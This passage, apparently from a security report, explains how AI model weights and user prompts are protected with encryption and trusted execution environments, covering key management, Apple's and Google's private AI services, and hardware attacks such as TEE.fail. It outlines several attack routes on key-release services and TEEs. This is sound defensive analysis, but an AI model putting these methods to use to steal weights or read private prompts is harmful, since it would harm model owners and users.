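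Giving each data centre its own data key doesn't solve the problem. A key stolen at one site wouldn't open the files at another, but the thief would already have a complete copy of the model from the first.

### Giving each GPU only its own share

Since each GPU holds only part of a large model, the owner could encrypt each part under a different data key. Suppose 40 GPUs each hold 25 GB of the one-terabyte model, as in the earlier loading example. Each GPU receives only the key for its own 25 GB, so a thief who breaks one GPU gets one-fortieth of the weights.

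A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would contain 2,500 such groups, and so 2,500 copies of each share. With the same chance of 1 in 100,000 per GPU, a thief still has a 63% chance of getting at least one share. The chance of getting a particular share is only 2.5%, and the chance of getting all 40 is 0.025 to the 40th power, which is effectively zero.

That last figure holds only if the breaks are independent. A thief with a method that works on one GPU can use it on 39 more. An operator with a complete group in the building doesn't need to search for the missing shares. For such an attacker, separate keys multiply the work by at most 40, and by much less if most of the effort went into developing the method. A thief with nearly all the shares might also be able to train replacements for the rest, though it is hard to predict how much training this would take for a large model.

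In NVIDIA's current designs, the keys go to the CVM, so an intruder there could collect all of them as they arrived. Using a separate key for each GPU would help only if each GPU decrypted its own share of the weights, as the Huawei prototype does with a whole model.

GPUs in an NVLink group also normally read and write one another's memory directly. A compromised GPU might therefore be able to read the other GPUs' shares of the weights, and encrypting NVLink wouldn't prevent this because it only protects data in transit. To prevent it, each GPU would have to keep its weights in memory that the others can't reach and send them only its results.

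Separate keys make more sense for shares held in different NVLink groups, each with its own CVM. An intruder who took over one group would get only that group's layers. But eight B300 GPUs have 2.3 TB of memory, and 72 have 20.7 TB, so a one-terabyte model fits comfortably in one group. Splitting it across groups purely for security would make each request take longer, because the network links between groups are slower than NVLink.

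## Managing the keys from training to retirement

The designs described so far start with an encrypted file and a working key-release service. Somebody has to make that file from a model that was probably readable throughout training. They then have to run the service for years as the surrounding hardware and software change, and eventually shut it down.

### Copies left over from training

Most training takes place outside a TEE, so the finished weights are readable. The training program also saves checkpoints, snapshots it can resume from after a failure. A 90-day run that saved one every hour would produce 2,160 of them, and the last few might be nearly as good as the finished model. Researchers then make further copies to test, fine-tune and compress the model. A thief needs only one copy, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may defeat all the later protection.

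The owner has to account for every unencrypted copy of the weights before relying on the encrypted one. The simplest approach is to harden the training servers, encrypt the finished weights, and destroy the originals immediately. Destroying them takes more than deleting the files, because deletion often leaves the contents on the drive and a nightly backup may already have copied them.

An owner can encrypt each checkpoint with its own key as the training program writes it. Destroying that key then makes every copy of the checkpoint useless, including forgotten ones. But an intruder on the training servers could still take the weights or the keys from memory during the run.

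AI companies also limit who can reach the weights at this stage. OpenAI said in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that more than one person had to approve access to storage that held sensitive weights, and that the access expired after a set time. Its network also blocked traffic to any destination that wasn't on an approved list. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that researchers work through hardened interfaces, so that fewer people can access the weights on their own.

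### Training inside a TEE

The owner could instead train the model inside a TEE, create the data key there, and let only encrypted weights out, so that no readable copy would ever exist outside the TEE. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the owner might have no direct access to the weights from the start of training.

Speed may not be the main obstacle. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested training and inference (running a finished model) on B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. They report that a well-configured system loses about 1–3% of its inference throughput, while standard software loses 30–40% because of avoidable settings. Part of the remaining slowdown depends on how much time the GPUs spend exchanging encrypted data over NVLink,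 which training does a great deal, so training could slow down more than inference. The tests also used a single server, whereas a large training run uses thousands, and the traffic between them travels outside NVLink.

The way researchers work is probably a bigger problem. They change the training code often, and each change produces a new measurement that somebody has to approve. They also need to debug failed runs, and a TEE disables the tools they would normally use. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research infrastructure had to change rapidly and that allowing exceptions to the security rules was sometimes vital.

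A company could run only the final fine-tuning, whose code changes less, in a TEE. This would help much less, because a thief could steal the model from before fine-tuning and repeat that step for a small fraction of the original training cost. For now, most owners will probably have to encrypt their checkpoints and protect the training servers with ordinary security measures.

### Where the key-release service runs

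Once the weights are encrypted, whoever controls the key-release service controls the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the service:

| Place | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key management system, in the owner's account | Easy to set up, and may already support attestation | The cloud company, or a thief with the owner's administrator account, could get around the policy |
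| A machine that belongs to the owner | A stolen cloud account is no longer enough to change the policy | The owner must build a secure service, check attestations correctly and protect the connection to it |
| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the protected environment | Difficult to build, and the key may disappear when the TEE stops |

The stolen administrator account mentioned earlier, which belongs to a model owner that uses Amazon's cloud, is their example of how the first arrangement can fail. The thief finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key protects them, and edits the key's policy to allow themselves to decrypt. Amazon's service then decrypts the weights for the thief, who never has to attack a TEE or see the key.

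Under Pattern Labs and Anthropic's strict reading, only the third arrangement satisfies RAND's rule for SL4 and SL5 that the TEE must generate and keep the key. But some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own, so the service has to keep the key in the TEE's encrypted memory and never shut down. If a power cut stopped every copy of the service, the key would be lost. An owner who had followed the advice to destroy the readable originals would then lose the model too.

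Running copies of the service at several sites would reduce this risk. A new copy would prove its identity to an existing one and receive the key from it. The rules for this exchange could be part of the measured program, so a thief couldn't change them with a stolen administrator account. But the owner will eventually need to update the program, and the old version must then have a rule for which new versions can receive the key. If it accepts any version signed with the owner's software-signing key, a thief would steal the signing key instead of the administrator account.

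### Protecting the policy from its administrators

A hardware security module can hold *M*, the key that wraps the data key, so that nobody can copy it. *Securing Enterprise Applications and AI Pipelines with Attestation Gated Secure Key Release* (Gururaj, 2025) describes Fortanix's key manager as certified to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The module protects *M* from theft, but it will still unwrap a data key for anyone the policy allows, so the policy needs protection too.

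Fortanix's product can require approval from a minimum number of people (a quorum), as well as attestation, before it releases a key. For a fleet that restarts servers every day, it would be more practical to require a quorum only for policy changes and let the service handle routine releases automatically.

The owner can also split *M* itself. Suppose *M* is 6. The owner picks a secret slope, 5, and gives three people the values of the line *y* = 6 + 5*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 16 and 21. Any two of them can work out the line and its value at *x* = 0, which is *M*. One person alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use remainders and much larger numbers, so that one share reveals nothing. Nobody can remove the need for two people by editing a policy, but once two people have reconstructed *M*, the running service holds all of it.

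Another safeguard is to require two systems to approve the release of a key. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a key broker that checks the CVM's attestation against its own policy. The broker then requests the key from a key management system, which applies a separate policy. A thief who edited only one of the two policies still couldn't get the key.

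The draft's sample setup also shows how easily an installer could undo this. It puts the broker and the key management system on the same machine, so an intruder there might take over both. The broker's administrator password is in a plain file, and a second file holds the same password for the program that runs the model. Anyone who read either file could sign in as the administrator. Bartock and colleagues state that the second file is only for the demonstration, and tell readers to delete the first after setup in a real system.

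### Logs and an offline service

The owner should also log every release of a key, so that an illicit one leaves a trace. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends recording which virtual machine requested the key, the versions of its software and of the policy, the time, the decision and the reason for any refusal. The log should leave out keys, customer data and confidential model names, and should be stored where the service's administrators can't alter it. Even a perfect log shows only that a machine received the key, not whether someone later copied it from that machine.

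For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key-release service offline by default and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. A thief with a stolen account would then have to wait for one of those moments, when somebody is more likely to be watching. This suits a model that runs for weeks on a few servers. In a large commercial deployment, some server is nearly always restarting, so the key-release service would rarely be offline.

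### Updating the software without locking out the servers

The service releases the key only for measurements that the owner has approved, so the owner has to approve new ones whenever a legitimate change alters them. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a new driver, operating-system kernel or inference server changes the measurements. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the service to refuse the key even if only the number of virtual processors in the CVM has changed. An operator who added virtual processors to handle more users would therefore be unable to load the model.

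NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires the owner or operator to update the expected measurements before the service releases production keys to changed software. A careful update might go as follows:

1. The owner builds the new version, records its measurements, and has several people approve them.
2. Engineers start one server with the new version and check that it can obtain a harmless test key. They also check that the service refuses an altered version.
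3. The owner adds the new measurements to the policy, and the operator restarts the servers in batches.
4. When the last server has been updated, the owner removes the old measurements.

If the operator does step 3 before the owner has approved the measurements, each server stops working when it restarts. During step 3, both versions can obtain the key, so a failed update doesn't take the service down. But if the update fixes a security flaw, an attacker can still start the old version and exploit the flaw.

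The danger becomes permanent if the owner forgets step 4. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The attacker starts a retired version with a known flaw, which still passes attestation, and then uses the flaw to take the weights. NVIDIA advises keeping the old measurements in case engineers need to reverse an update. The owner can keep them on file, but should remove them from the active policy and require a new approval before restoring them.

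If the old version of a model has a severe flaw, the owner may want to withdraw it at once. Withdrawing it prevents more servers from starting it, but servers already using it keep the key and continue running it until somebody shuts them down. The owner then has to choose between an immediate outage and a period of known risk.

Emergencies create pressure to skip these steps. Under NVIDIA's guidance, the operator may restart or replace a CVM to restore service, but this doesn't give them a readable key or a way to log in. If the repair changes a measured component, key release stops until someone reviews and approves the new measurement.

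### Replacing and reselling GPUs

A policy that accepts any genuine H100 keeps working when a technician swaps one H100 for another. Under a policy that names individual chips, the server can't load the model until the new GPU is on the list. An owner can avoid most of the delay by approving spare GPUs in advance, but must then guard each spare as carefully as a working GPU.

A GPU keeps its fused key when its owner sells it, so the model owner has to remove the GPU from the list of approved devices before it leaves the building. The same applies to a broken GPU sent away for repair, because it may work again later, and someone with laboratory equipment might extract its key.

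The operator also needs to clear any weights from the server. NVIDIA's design keeps temporary readable files inside the CVM's protected storage and deletes them when the CVM shuts down. This clean-up may not run after a crash, so the operator shouldn't assume the storage is empty.

### When a chip maker's service is unreachable

Attestation usually depends on companies other than the model owner and the operator. NVIDIA supplies expected measurements, reports revoked certificates, and runs an online service that verifies GPU reports. Fortanix's product also uses AMD's or Intel's service to check the main processor. The NIST prototype needs a subscription to Intel's Trust Authority, and its key broker relies on the signed result from that service.

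Suppose a server needs five such services to start. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five are available 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵), and no server could obtain a key for about 44 hours a year. Servers already running would normally be unaffected, because attestation typically happens only once, at startup, according to NVIDIA.

The owner can run a verifier locally and store copies of the manufacturers' data, as isolated sites already must, but those copies expire. A strict verifier rejects expired data, so an isolated site could be unable to restart any of its servers after a power cut. NVIDIA lists missing or expired data among the failures that should block release of the key, along with an outage of the key management system.

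A looser verifier might accept stored revocation data for 30 days. The site could then operate for a month without a connection, but the verifier might also accept a GPU certificate up to 30 days after NVIDIA revoked it. The safer compromise is a short limit, a routine for delivering new data by hand, and an alarm well before the old data expire.

### What revocation can undo

To revoke a device or a program, the owner deletes its entry from the policy, and the service refuses its next request. In one of NVIDIA's acceptance tests, the owner disables a model's key, and the model should then fail to load at the next startup. Under NVIDIA's change-control guidance, someone should also record who disabled the key, why, what this affected and how the owner will approve a recovery.

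None of this affects a server that already has what it needs to run the model. The CVM may still hold the data key, and the GPU holds decrypted weights, which can be used without a key. If a thief has copied either, the owner cannot take the copy back.

The owner may also replace the keys, in two ways. Re-wrapping encrypts the same data key under a new wrapping key. In a toy version that wraps by addition, a wrapping key of 6 turns the data key, 8, into 14. If the owner changes the wrapping key to 15, the wrapped key becomes 23. The encrypted weights remain 20, 15 and 38, so re-wrapping takes a fraction of a second even for a one-terabyte model. NVIDIA's *Control Plane Operations* describes the same two layers for passwords and other secrets in a cloud-management product, where one master key wraps many lower keys.

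Re-encrypting changes the data key itself. With a new data key of 10, the stored weights become 22, 17 and 40. A program inside a TEE has to decrypt the whole file and encrypt it again with the new key, and the owner must then send it to every site again. At 10 gigabits per second, sending one terabyte takes at least 13 minutes per copy.

The right response depends on what has leaked:

| What has leaked | What the owner should do | What stays exposed |
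|---|---|---|
| Nothing (routine replacement) | Re-wrap the data key | Nothing |
| The wrapping key | Replace it, re-encrypt the weights and delete the old files | The model, if the thief has both the old wrapped key and the old encrypted file |
| The data key | Re-encrypt the weights and delete the old files | The model, if the thief has the old encrypted file |
| A GPU's signing key | Remove the GPU from the policy and ask the manufacturer to revoke its certificate | Anything the service has already released to an imitation of that GPU |
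| Readable weights | Find and close the leak | The whole model |

Re-wrapping a leaked data key doesn't help, because the key still decrypts the unchanged file. Re-encrypting the weights under a new key helps only if the thief hasn't already copied the old file. The scheme lets owners keep encrypted weights on storage they don't trust, so they should assume that somebody has a copy. Re-encryption therefore mainly protects against thieves who got the key but never had access to the storage.

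Replacing keys routinely still limits the damage from a future leak. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key to protect too many copies of a model, since one leak would expose them all. They also warn that large weight files could exceed a cipher's safe limit. With AES-GCM and randomly chosen nonces, the standard limit is 2³² encryptions under one key. An owner who encrypts each tensor separately could encrypt the one-terabyte model, which has about 1,900 tensors, some 2.3 million times before reaching that limit. Using a new data key for each version keeps the owner far below it.

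### Short leases and erasure

An owner can make access expire automatically by giving each server a lease, which is permission to use the key for a limited time. To renew it, the server must pass attestation again. The lease runs out if the owner has revoked the server, or if the operator has cut its network connection to keep the revocation from reaching it. Fortanix's product already uses short-lived certificates in its key-release process, though a certificate's expiry only prevents new requests.

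Suppose a lease lasts 24 hours and servers try to renew it after 12. A revoked server can run for up to 24 more hours. An outage of the key-release service stops no servers for the first 12 hours, because every lease has at least that long left. With a one-hour lease renewed after 30 minutes, a revoked server stops within an hour, but an hour-long outage also stops the entire fleet. Renewals add little load. If 100,000 GPUs run in groups of eight, 12,500 CVMs renewing every 12 hours would send about one request every 3.5 seconds.

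When the lease ends, the program has to stop the model, overwrite the weights in GPU memory and in the CVM, and then erase the data key. If it only erased the key, the GPU could go on running the model from the weights in its memory. The program also needs a clock that the operator can't set back.

These controls depend on the approved program working as intended. A lease works well against an operator who tries to keep using a model after a contract ends, because the operator can't alter the program. It offers little protection against an intruder who has broken into the program, because the intruder could ignore the deadline or copy the weights before it. Renewed attestation might not reveal the intruder either, because the measurements describe the software as it was when it loaded, and an attack on a running program may leave them unchanged.

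When an owner retires a model, they can make the encrypted copies useless by destroying every copy of the data key and of the keys that wrap it. A retired model no longer has to serve users, so an owner who wants to keep it for research can instead move the keys to offline storage, as certificate authorities do with their root keys.

### Recorded traffic and future quantum computers

A thief may also steal the encrypted weights today and wait for a way to decrypt them, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The possibilities Pattern Labs and Anthropic list include a later break-in at the key management system, advances in codebreaking, and quantum computers.

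Quantum computers threaten the scheme's public-key encryption much more than its AES encryption. The best known general quantum attack on AES with a 256-bit key would reduce the work from about 2²⁵⁶ guesses to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far out of reach. The encrypted file would stay secure, as would a data key wrapped with AES. But a large quantum computer could factor the numbers used in RSA, the type of public-key encryption in the toy example with 33 and 3, and could break the elliptic-curve methods that many systems use instead.

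The weak point is therefore the handover of the data key to the CVM, which an operator could record, as described earlier. The NIST prototype uses RSA for this step. A permanent decryption key in each chip would have the same weakness if it used RSA or elliptic curves, and a thief wouldn't need to record traffic, because the owner would store the wrapped keys beside the file.

ML-KEM, the quantum-resistant method in Corvex's product, closes this gap. BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* (2026) identifies the version as Kyber-768, the middle of three strengths. Its security relies on the difficulty of solving large sets of equations that contain small random errors, which no known quantum method can do efficiently. The CVM sends the service a 1,184-byte public key, and the service returns 1,088 bytes from which only the CVM can calculate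 a shared secret. The service then encrypts the data key with AES under that secret. The exchange adds about two kilobytes, which is negligible for a one-terabyte model.

Signatures are less urgent, because forging one in 2045 doesn't reveal a key that the service released in 2026. But a quantum computer could eventually forge reports from chips whose fused keys use ECDSA, and nobody can replace a fused key. Owners would have to stop accepting those chips before such forgeries became possible.

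It is uncertain whether anyone will still want today's weights by then. Newer models may make them commercially worthless, although a model that could help someone build a weapon might remain dangerous. Since the change requires so little, an owner has good reason to make it before first releasing a model's key. Switching later wouldn't protect the weights if a thief had already recorded the encrypted file and the key exchange.

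## Encrypting prompts and answers for the GPU that serves them

OpenAI's 2024 proposal covered users' data as well as weights. OpenAI wanted each user's device to encrypt a request for the specific GPUs that would answer it, so that the company running the model couldn't read the request. By late 2026 Apple and Google both ran services that came close to this, although the device encrypted requests for a protected server, not for a key inside a GPU.

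### Encrypting before anyone has chosen a server

A server that needs the weights requests the data key, so the key-release service can identify which machine will receive it. A prompt, however, has no fixed destination when the user sends it. The user's device has to encrypt the prompt before a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests across many servers, picks a server with spare capacity.

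Ordinary web encryption (TLS) avoids the problem because it usually ends at the load balancer, which decrypts the prompt and passes it on. But this lets the provider read every prompt and answer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the example of a load balancer that records thousands of users' requests while engineers look for a fault.

The device could ask to be assigned a server and then encrypt its request for that one, but the extra exchange takes time, and the server may be busy when the request arrives. Or the servers could share one private key, but then an intruder who extracted it from any server could read every user's requests.

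Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles Apple Intelligence tasks that are too demanding for a phone. Its load balancer gives the phone a short list of servers, which Apple calls nodes, that are likely to be free. The phone encrypts the request once with a fresh request key and wraps that key separately for each node on the list.

Suppose the prompt is the number 50 and the request key is 6, so the encrypted prompt is 56. Two nodes are likely to be free, with the public keys (33, 3) and (85, 3) from the earlier examples. 6³ is 216, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 33 and 46 when divided by 85. The phone sends 56, 18 and 46. Either node can recover the 6 and then the 50, but the load balancer and the other nodes can't.

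If, for illustration, a fleet had 5,000 nodes and each phone wrapped its key for 10 of them, an intruder in one node could decrypt at most about 0.2% of requests. Wrapping the key for more nodes makes it more likely that one of them is free, but it also lets each node decrypt more requests.

### Hiding who is asking

An attacker who has broken into one node and wants a particular person's requests would need to steer them to that node. Apple tries to prevent this by hiding the sender's identity from the load balancer. The phone sends its request through a relay that another company runs. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) names Cloudflare as the operator. The relay receives the phone's internet address but can't decrypt the request, and it passes the request to Apple's servers without the address. The separation fails if the relay's operator and Apple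 combine their records.

Apple also has to check that a request comes from a device that may use the service, and an ordinary login would identify the user. It uses blind signatures instead. Suppose Apple's signing key has the public part (33, 3) and the private part 7, and the phone wants a signature on the token 5 without showing the 5 to Apple:

1. The phone picks a secret blinding number, 2, and calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7 when divided by 33. It sends the 7 and proves who it is.
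2. Apple raises 7 to the power 7, divides by 33, and returns the remainder, 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by its blinding number and gets 14, which is Apple's signature on 5.
4. Later, the phone presents 5 and 14 anonymously. Apple calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5 when divided by 33, so the signature is valid.

Apple saw 7 and 28 together with the user's identity, and later sees 5 and 14 without it. It can't match the two pairs, because many other tokens could have produced the same 7. For example, the token 10 with the blinding number 16 would also have produced it.

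Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the PCC software on iPhones and Macs and found that it uses two kinds of token. A long-lived token shows that a device may use PCC. The device exchanges it for a batch of one-time tokens and attaches one to each request. It also puts the long-lived token inside the encrypted request, so that Apple could later block devices that abuse the service.

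The researchers found a weakness in this arrangement. Each one-time token contains a fingerprint of the long-lived token mixed with a random value. Anyone with both tokens and the random value can tell which requests came from the same device, though not whose device it is. Only the node that answers a request receives all three, so an attacker would first have to break into nodes. The researchers also used a one-time token two to five times. According to a conference talk by Dittmar and colleagues, Apple clarified its documentation after they reported their findings, but left the protocol and its checks unchanged.

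### Where the encryption ends

Several companies offer to keep prompts encrypted until they reach a TEE, but this is not always the TEE that runs the model. Phala, a confidential computing company, encrypts prompts for a gateway in a TEE, which then passes them to a model. Phala warns in its documentation that the gateway can read the prompts, and advises customers who also want evidence about the model's provider to choose a confidential model.

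In June 2026 Google Cloud released open-source software that lets a customer build the longer version. According to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), the customer's application checks the attestation of the server that runs the model, then encrypts prompts so that only this server can read them.

Google's service, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models for Pixel phone features such as summaries in the Recorder app (Google, *Private AI Compute*). It handles load balancing with a front-end server inside a TEE. The phone encrypts its request for this server, which decrypts it, chooses the next machine and encrypts the request again. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a chain of servers that check each other's credentials before passing anything on, until the request reaches Google's TPUs. The phone checks only the start of this chain and relies on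 the servers to check the rest.

Google uses AMD's TEE for the main processors. It describes the TPU platform as "hardened", with properties comparable to a typical TEE. This fits the earlier survey, which found a root of trust in TPUs but no confidential computing on the chip. Users therefore have to rely more on Google's account of the TPU platform than on evidence from an independent chip maker.

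| Where the prompt first becomes readable | Example | What else can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's load balancer | Ordinary TLS | Any of the provider's systems behind it |
| A gateway in a TEE | Phala | The model's server, which may lack a TEE |
| A front-end server in a TEE | Google's Private AI Compute | The approved servers and TPUs further along |
| The approved node that takes the request | Apple's PCC | Any approved nodes that help with it |
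| The accelerator | OpenAI's proposal, and Huawei's prototype on one chip | Any other accelerators that share the model |

### Private Cloud Compute on NVIDIA GPUs

Apple first built PCC entirely on its own chips, in its own data centres. On 8 June 2026, MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that Apple was extending it to Google Cloud. The new servers combine NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip and Intel processors that run CVMs.

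These GPUs have no permanent decryption key, so something else has to hold the private keys for users' requests. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says those keys sit in a separate CVM that takes no outside input. An intruder who uses a malicious prompt to take over the program that reads it therefore doesn't immediately get the keys.

Apple now relies on a data centre that it doesn't control, and has added two safeguards. It keeps a public, append-only record of every piece of Google hardware in the PCC fleet, so that nobody can quietly add a tampered server. For components that could leak user data, it also requires attestation from at least two independent companies' roots of trust. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that under this arrangement users must trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains. Requiring two roots helps against a forged report from one vendor,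 but not against a flaw in any single component that lets an attacker read the data directly.

Apple announced the service before it was finished and planned to add the full set of protections gradually over the summer. It is unclear whether Apple had added them all by late 2026.

### What happens after decryption

Once a server decrypts a prompt, copies of it can spread. Batches and caches can stay inside the protected area, but some log entries, some safety reports and most calls to outside tools have to leave it.

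A GPU saves a lot of work by processing many users' requests in a batch, because it can read the weights once for all of them. A batch of 64 requests produces 64 tokens per pass through the weights, but it also puts 64 people's prompts in the memory of one program. A TEE keeps the operator out of that memory but doesn't separate the users from one another, so a bug could send one person's answer to someone else. Apple limits the damage by first reading each request in its own process and by restarting the shared software after a short time.

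**Caches.** As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. A model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer needs about 330 KB per token, or 2.7 GB for a prompt of 8,192 tokens. Operators may want to move such a large cache to ordinary memory or disk between messages. The protected program must encrypt it first, because someone who knows the model could probably reconstruct much of the prompt from it.

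Operators can also save work by sharing a cache among users whose prompts begin with the same text. A stranger could then guess the start of a confidential document, submit the guess, and see whether the answer comes unusually fast. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this, but the operator can no longer reuse work across users.

Apple originally promised that PCC would delete all of a user's data after returning the answer. A node also encrypts its disk with a random key that it replaces at every restart, which makes any leftover data unreadable. But according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, Apple's security guide now describes an agent for longer conversations that keeps a limited amount of information between requests.

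**Logs.** Engineers need some information about faults, but an ordinary error log can easily include the prompt that caused the error. PCC nodes have no general logging system and can release only log entries and measurements whose format Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. Google blocks all data from leaving Private AI Compute unless a rule allows it, and says it collects usage statistics only in anonymous totals. These restrictions also make billing harder. Mortensen notes that a provider can't charge a customer for tokens without linking the customer to the requests that used them.

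**Safety monitoring.** AI companies normally look for misuse by examining stored conversations. With encrypted prompts, the monitoring program has to run inside the protected area, as it does in Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp. The program can refuse a dangerous request without the prompt leaving that area, but the prompt does leave if the program sends the conversation to a human reviewer. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that they are private even from OpenAI, but that its automated checks might still pass serious cases to a small team of people. The privacy of such a service depends on how narrowly the program defines a serious case, and users can judge that only if they can inspect the program.

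**Outside tools.** A model that searches the web or books a flight has to send another company details of what the user wants. Apple runs some tools on other PCC nodes, and the first node checks their attestations on the user's behalf. For some databases outside the protected area, Apple uses private information retrieval to hide which record a node looks up.

One form of this technique uses homomorphic encryption. Suppose a server holds the records 12, 7 and 30, and the node wants the second. The node sends encrypted versions of 0, 1 and 0, which look like random numbers to the server. The server multiplies each record by its encrypted number and adds the results to get an encrypted 7 that only the node can read. This method can't hide a flight booking from the airline, and it suits a fixed database much better than the whole web because the server has to process every record for each lookup.

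### How a user can check the software

To check a node's attestation automatically, the user's device needs a list of acceptable measurements. If the provider could send each phone a private list, it could include a spying version of the software in one person's list. Apple therefore publishes the measurements in a public log that it can add to but not secretly edit, and phones use only nodes whose software is in the log.

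Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of fingerprints. With four software releases, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a fingerprint function *H*, the log publishes a single value, the root:

root = *H*(*H*(*a*, *b*), *H*(*c*, *d*))

To prove that *c* is in the log, the provider sends *d* and *H*(*a*, *b*) to the phone. The phone already has *c*, so it can calculate the root and compare it with the published one. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. If the provider changes an old entry, the root changes. The provider could still show one phone a false log with a different root, so phones or outside observers have to compare the roots they receive.

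Outsiders can use a public log to find a version that spies on users only if they can also get the software and have enough time to study it. Apple publishes the compiled programs within 90 days of logging them, so a harmful release could run for up to three months before researchers could examine it. Apple also offers a version of a PCC node that researchers can run on a Mac. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces the release of source code for some important components, including the one that creates and checks attestations.

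However, Dittmar and colleagues report that nobody outside Apple can compile this source code into an identical program, so researchers can't confirm that the nodes run it. The published code checks the signature on the long-lived token, but in their experiments the nodes accepted tokens whose signatures the team had overwritten with zeros. The check seems to be present but switched off. An attacker still needs a valid one-time token, so the immediate harm is small, but the case shows that reading source code doesn't reveal how a service is configured.

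Google gives outsiders less to examine. In November 2025 it published fingerprints of the programs behind Private AI Compute and promised to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. Until then, Google's internal services determine which servers pass attestation. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed parts of the system for Google, including the front-end server's source code, but not the AMD-based platform or the phone apps. NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through the relay could identify users under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

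All these checks also assume that the attestation comes from a genuine server. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A dishonest Apple could certify a fake node that reported approved software while running something else. Apple has an outside observer monitor how it certifies nodes. In Google's data centres, the second root of trust would make this kind of fraud harder.

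### Two secrets in one program

The program that runs the model handles both the weights and the prompts, and it can protect one while leaking the other. It could send every prompt to the model owner, which an owner who cared only about the weights would accept, or it could keep every user's prompts private but print any weight on request.

The owner and the users therefore need separate lists of approved software. Suppose the owner has approved versions A and B, and the public log that users' devices rely on contains B and C. Only B can receive both the weights and the prompts. If the owner finds a flaw in B and needs to replace it within hours, users must either accept the new version before outsiders have had time to study it or go without the service.

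The lists also differ in who must be able to read the code. An owner can review a secret program in private, but users need the program to be public, or at least reviewed by someone they trust. Publishing it may reveal how the model works, which RAND treats as a secret worth protecting in its own right. The general loader from Pattern Labs and Anthropic reduces this conflict because it contains no secrets, but only if each model's details can stay in the encrypted files.

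Encrypting prompts and answers makes it harder to catch thieves who work through ordinary requests, for example by using a flaw to extract a few weights at a time or by collecting millions of answers to train an imitation. An owner would normally look for them by examining answers and linking requests from the same customer, but encryption hides the answers and blind signatures are designed to prevent the linking. The owner can still limit how many tokens each device gets, and Dittmar and colleagues hit such a limit after about 1,000 requests in a day. But they also obtained six long-lived tokens in a row from a single device, and used more than 60 such tokens to send over 40,000 requests.

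## How the protection can be broken

A thief can get the weights in decrypted form by impersonating an approved machine, obtaining the data key some other way, or copying the weights after a server has decrypted them. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack of the first kind on fully updated Intel servers. Their equipment cost less than $1,000.

### Stealing a processor's identity

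The main processor encrypts a CVM's memory, but that memory sits on modules that anyone with physical access to the server can unplug. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, but the team used second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

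The recordings were useful because the processor's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Suppose the processor adds a secret number, 41, to whatever it stores at one address. When a program stores a 3 there, an observer sees 44. An observer who knows that the program stored a 3 at that moment can recognise a 3 whenever 44 appears at that address again, even without knowing the secret number. With enough known values, the observer can build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the originals.

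Chuang and colleagues used this against a small Intel program that all of a machine's attestations depend on. The program uses its private key a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects an entry from a table in memory. By recognising the encrypted entries, the researchers recovered the key from a single signing operation, on a machine that Intel's own check had rated "UpToDate". They could then sign a report describing any software they liked, without running it in a TEE.

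Intel's earlier chips for PCs varied the encryption with every write, so a dictionary would have been useless. Intel dropped this feature from its server chips when it raised the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. According to the researchers, Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors.

Two related attacks became public shortly before TEE.fail. Both targeted SGX, an Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

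| Attack | Memory type | Design flaw it uses | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Equal values look equal when encrypted | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | The processor doesn't notice when two addresses lead to the same place in memory | Access to read and change SGX memory, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Equal values look equal when encrypted | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an AMD CVM |

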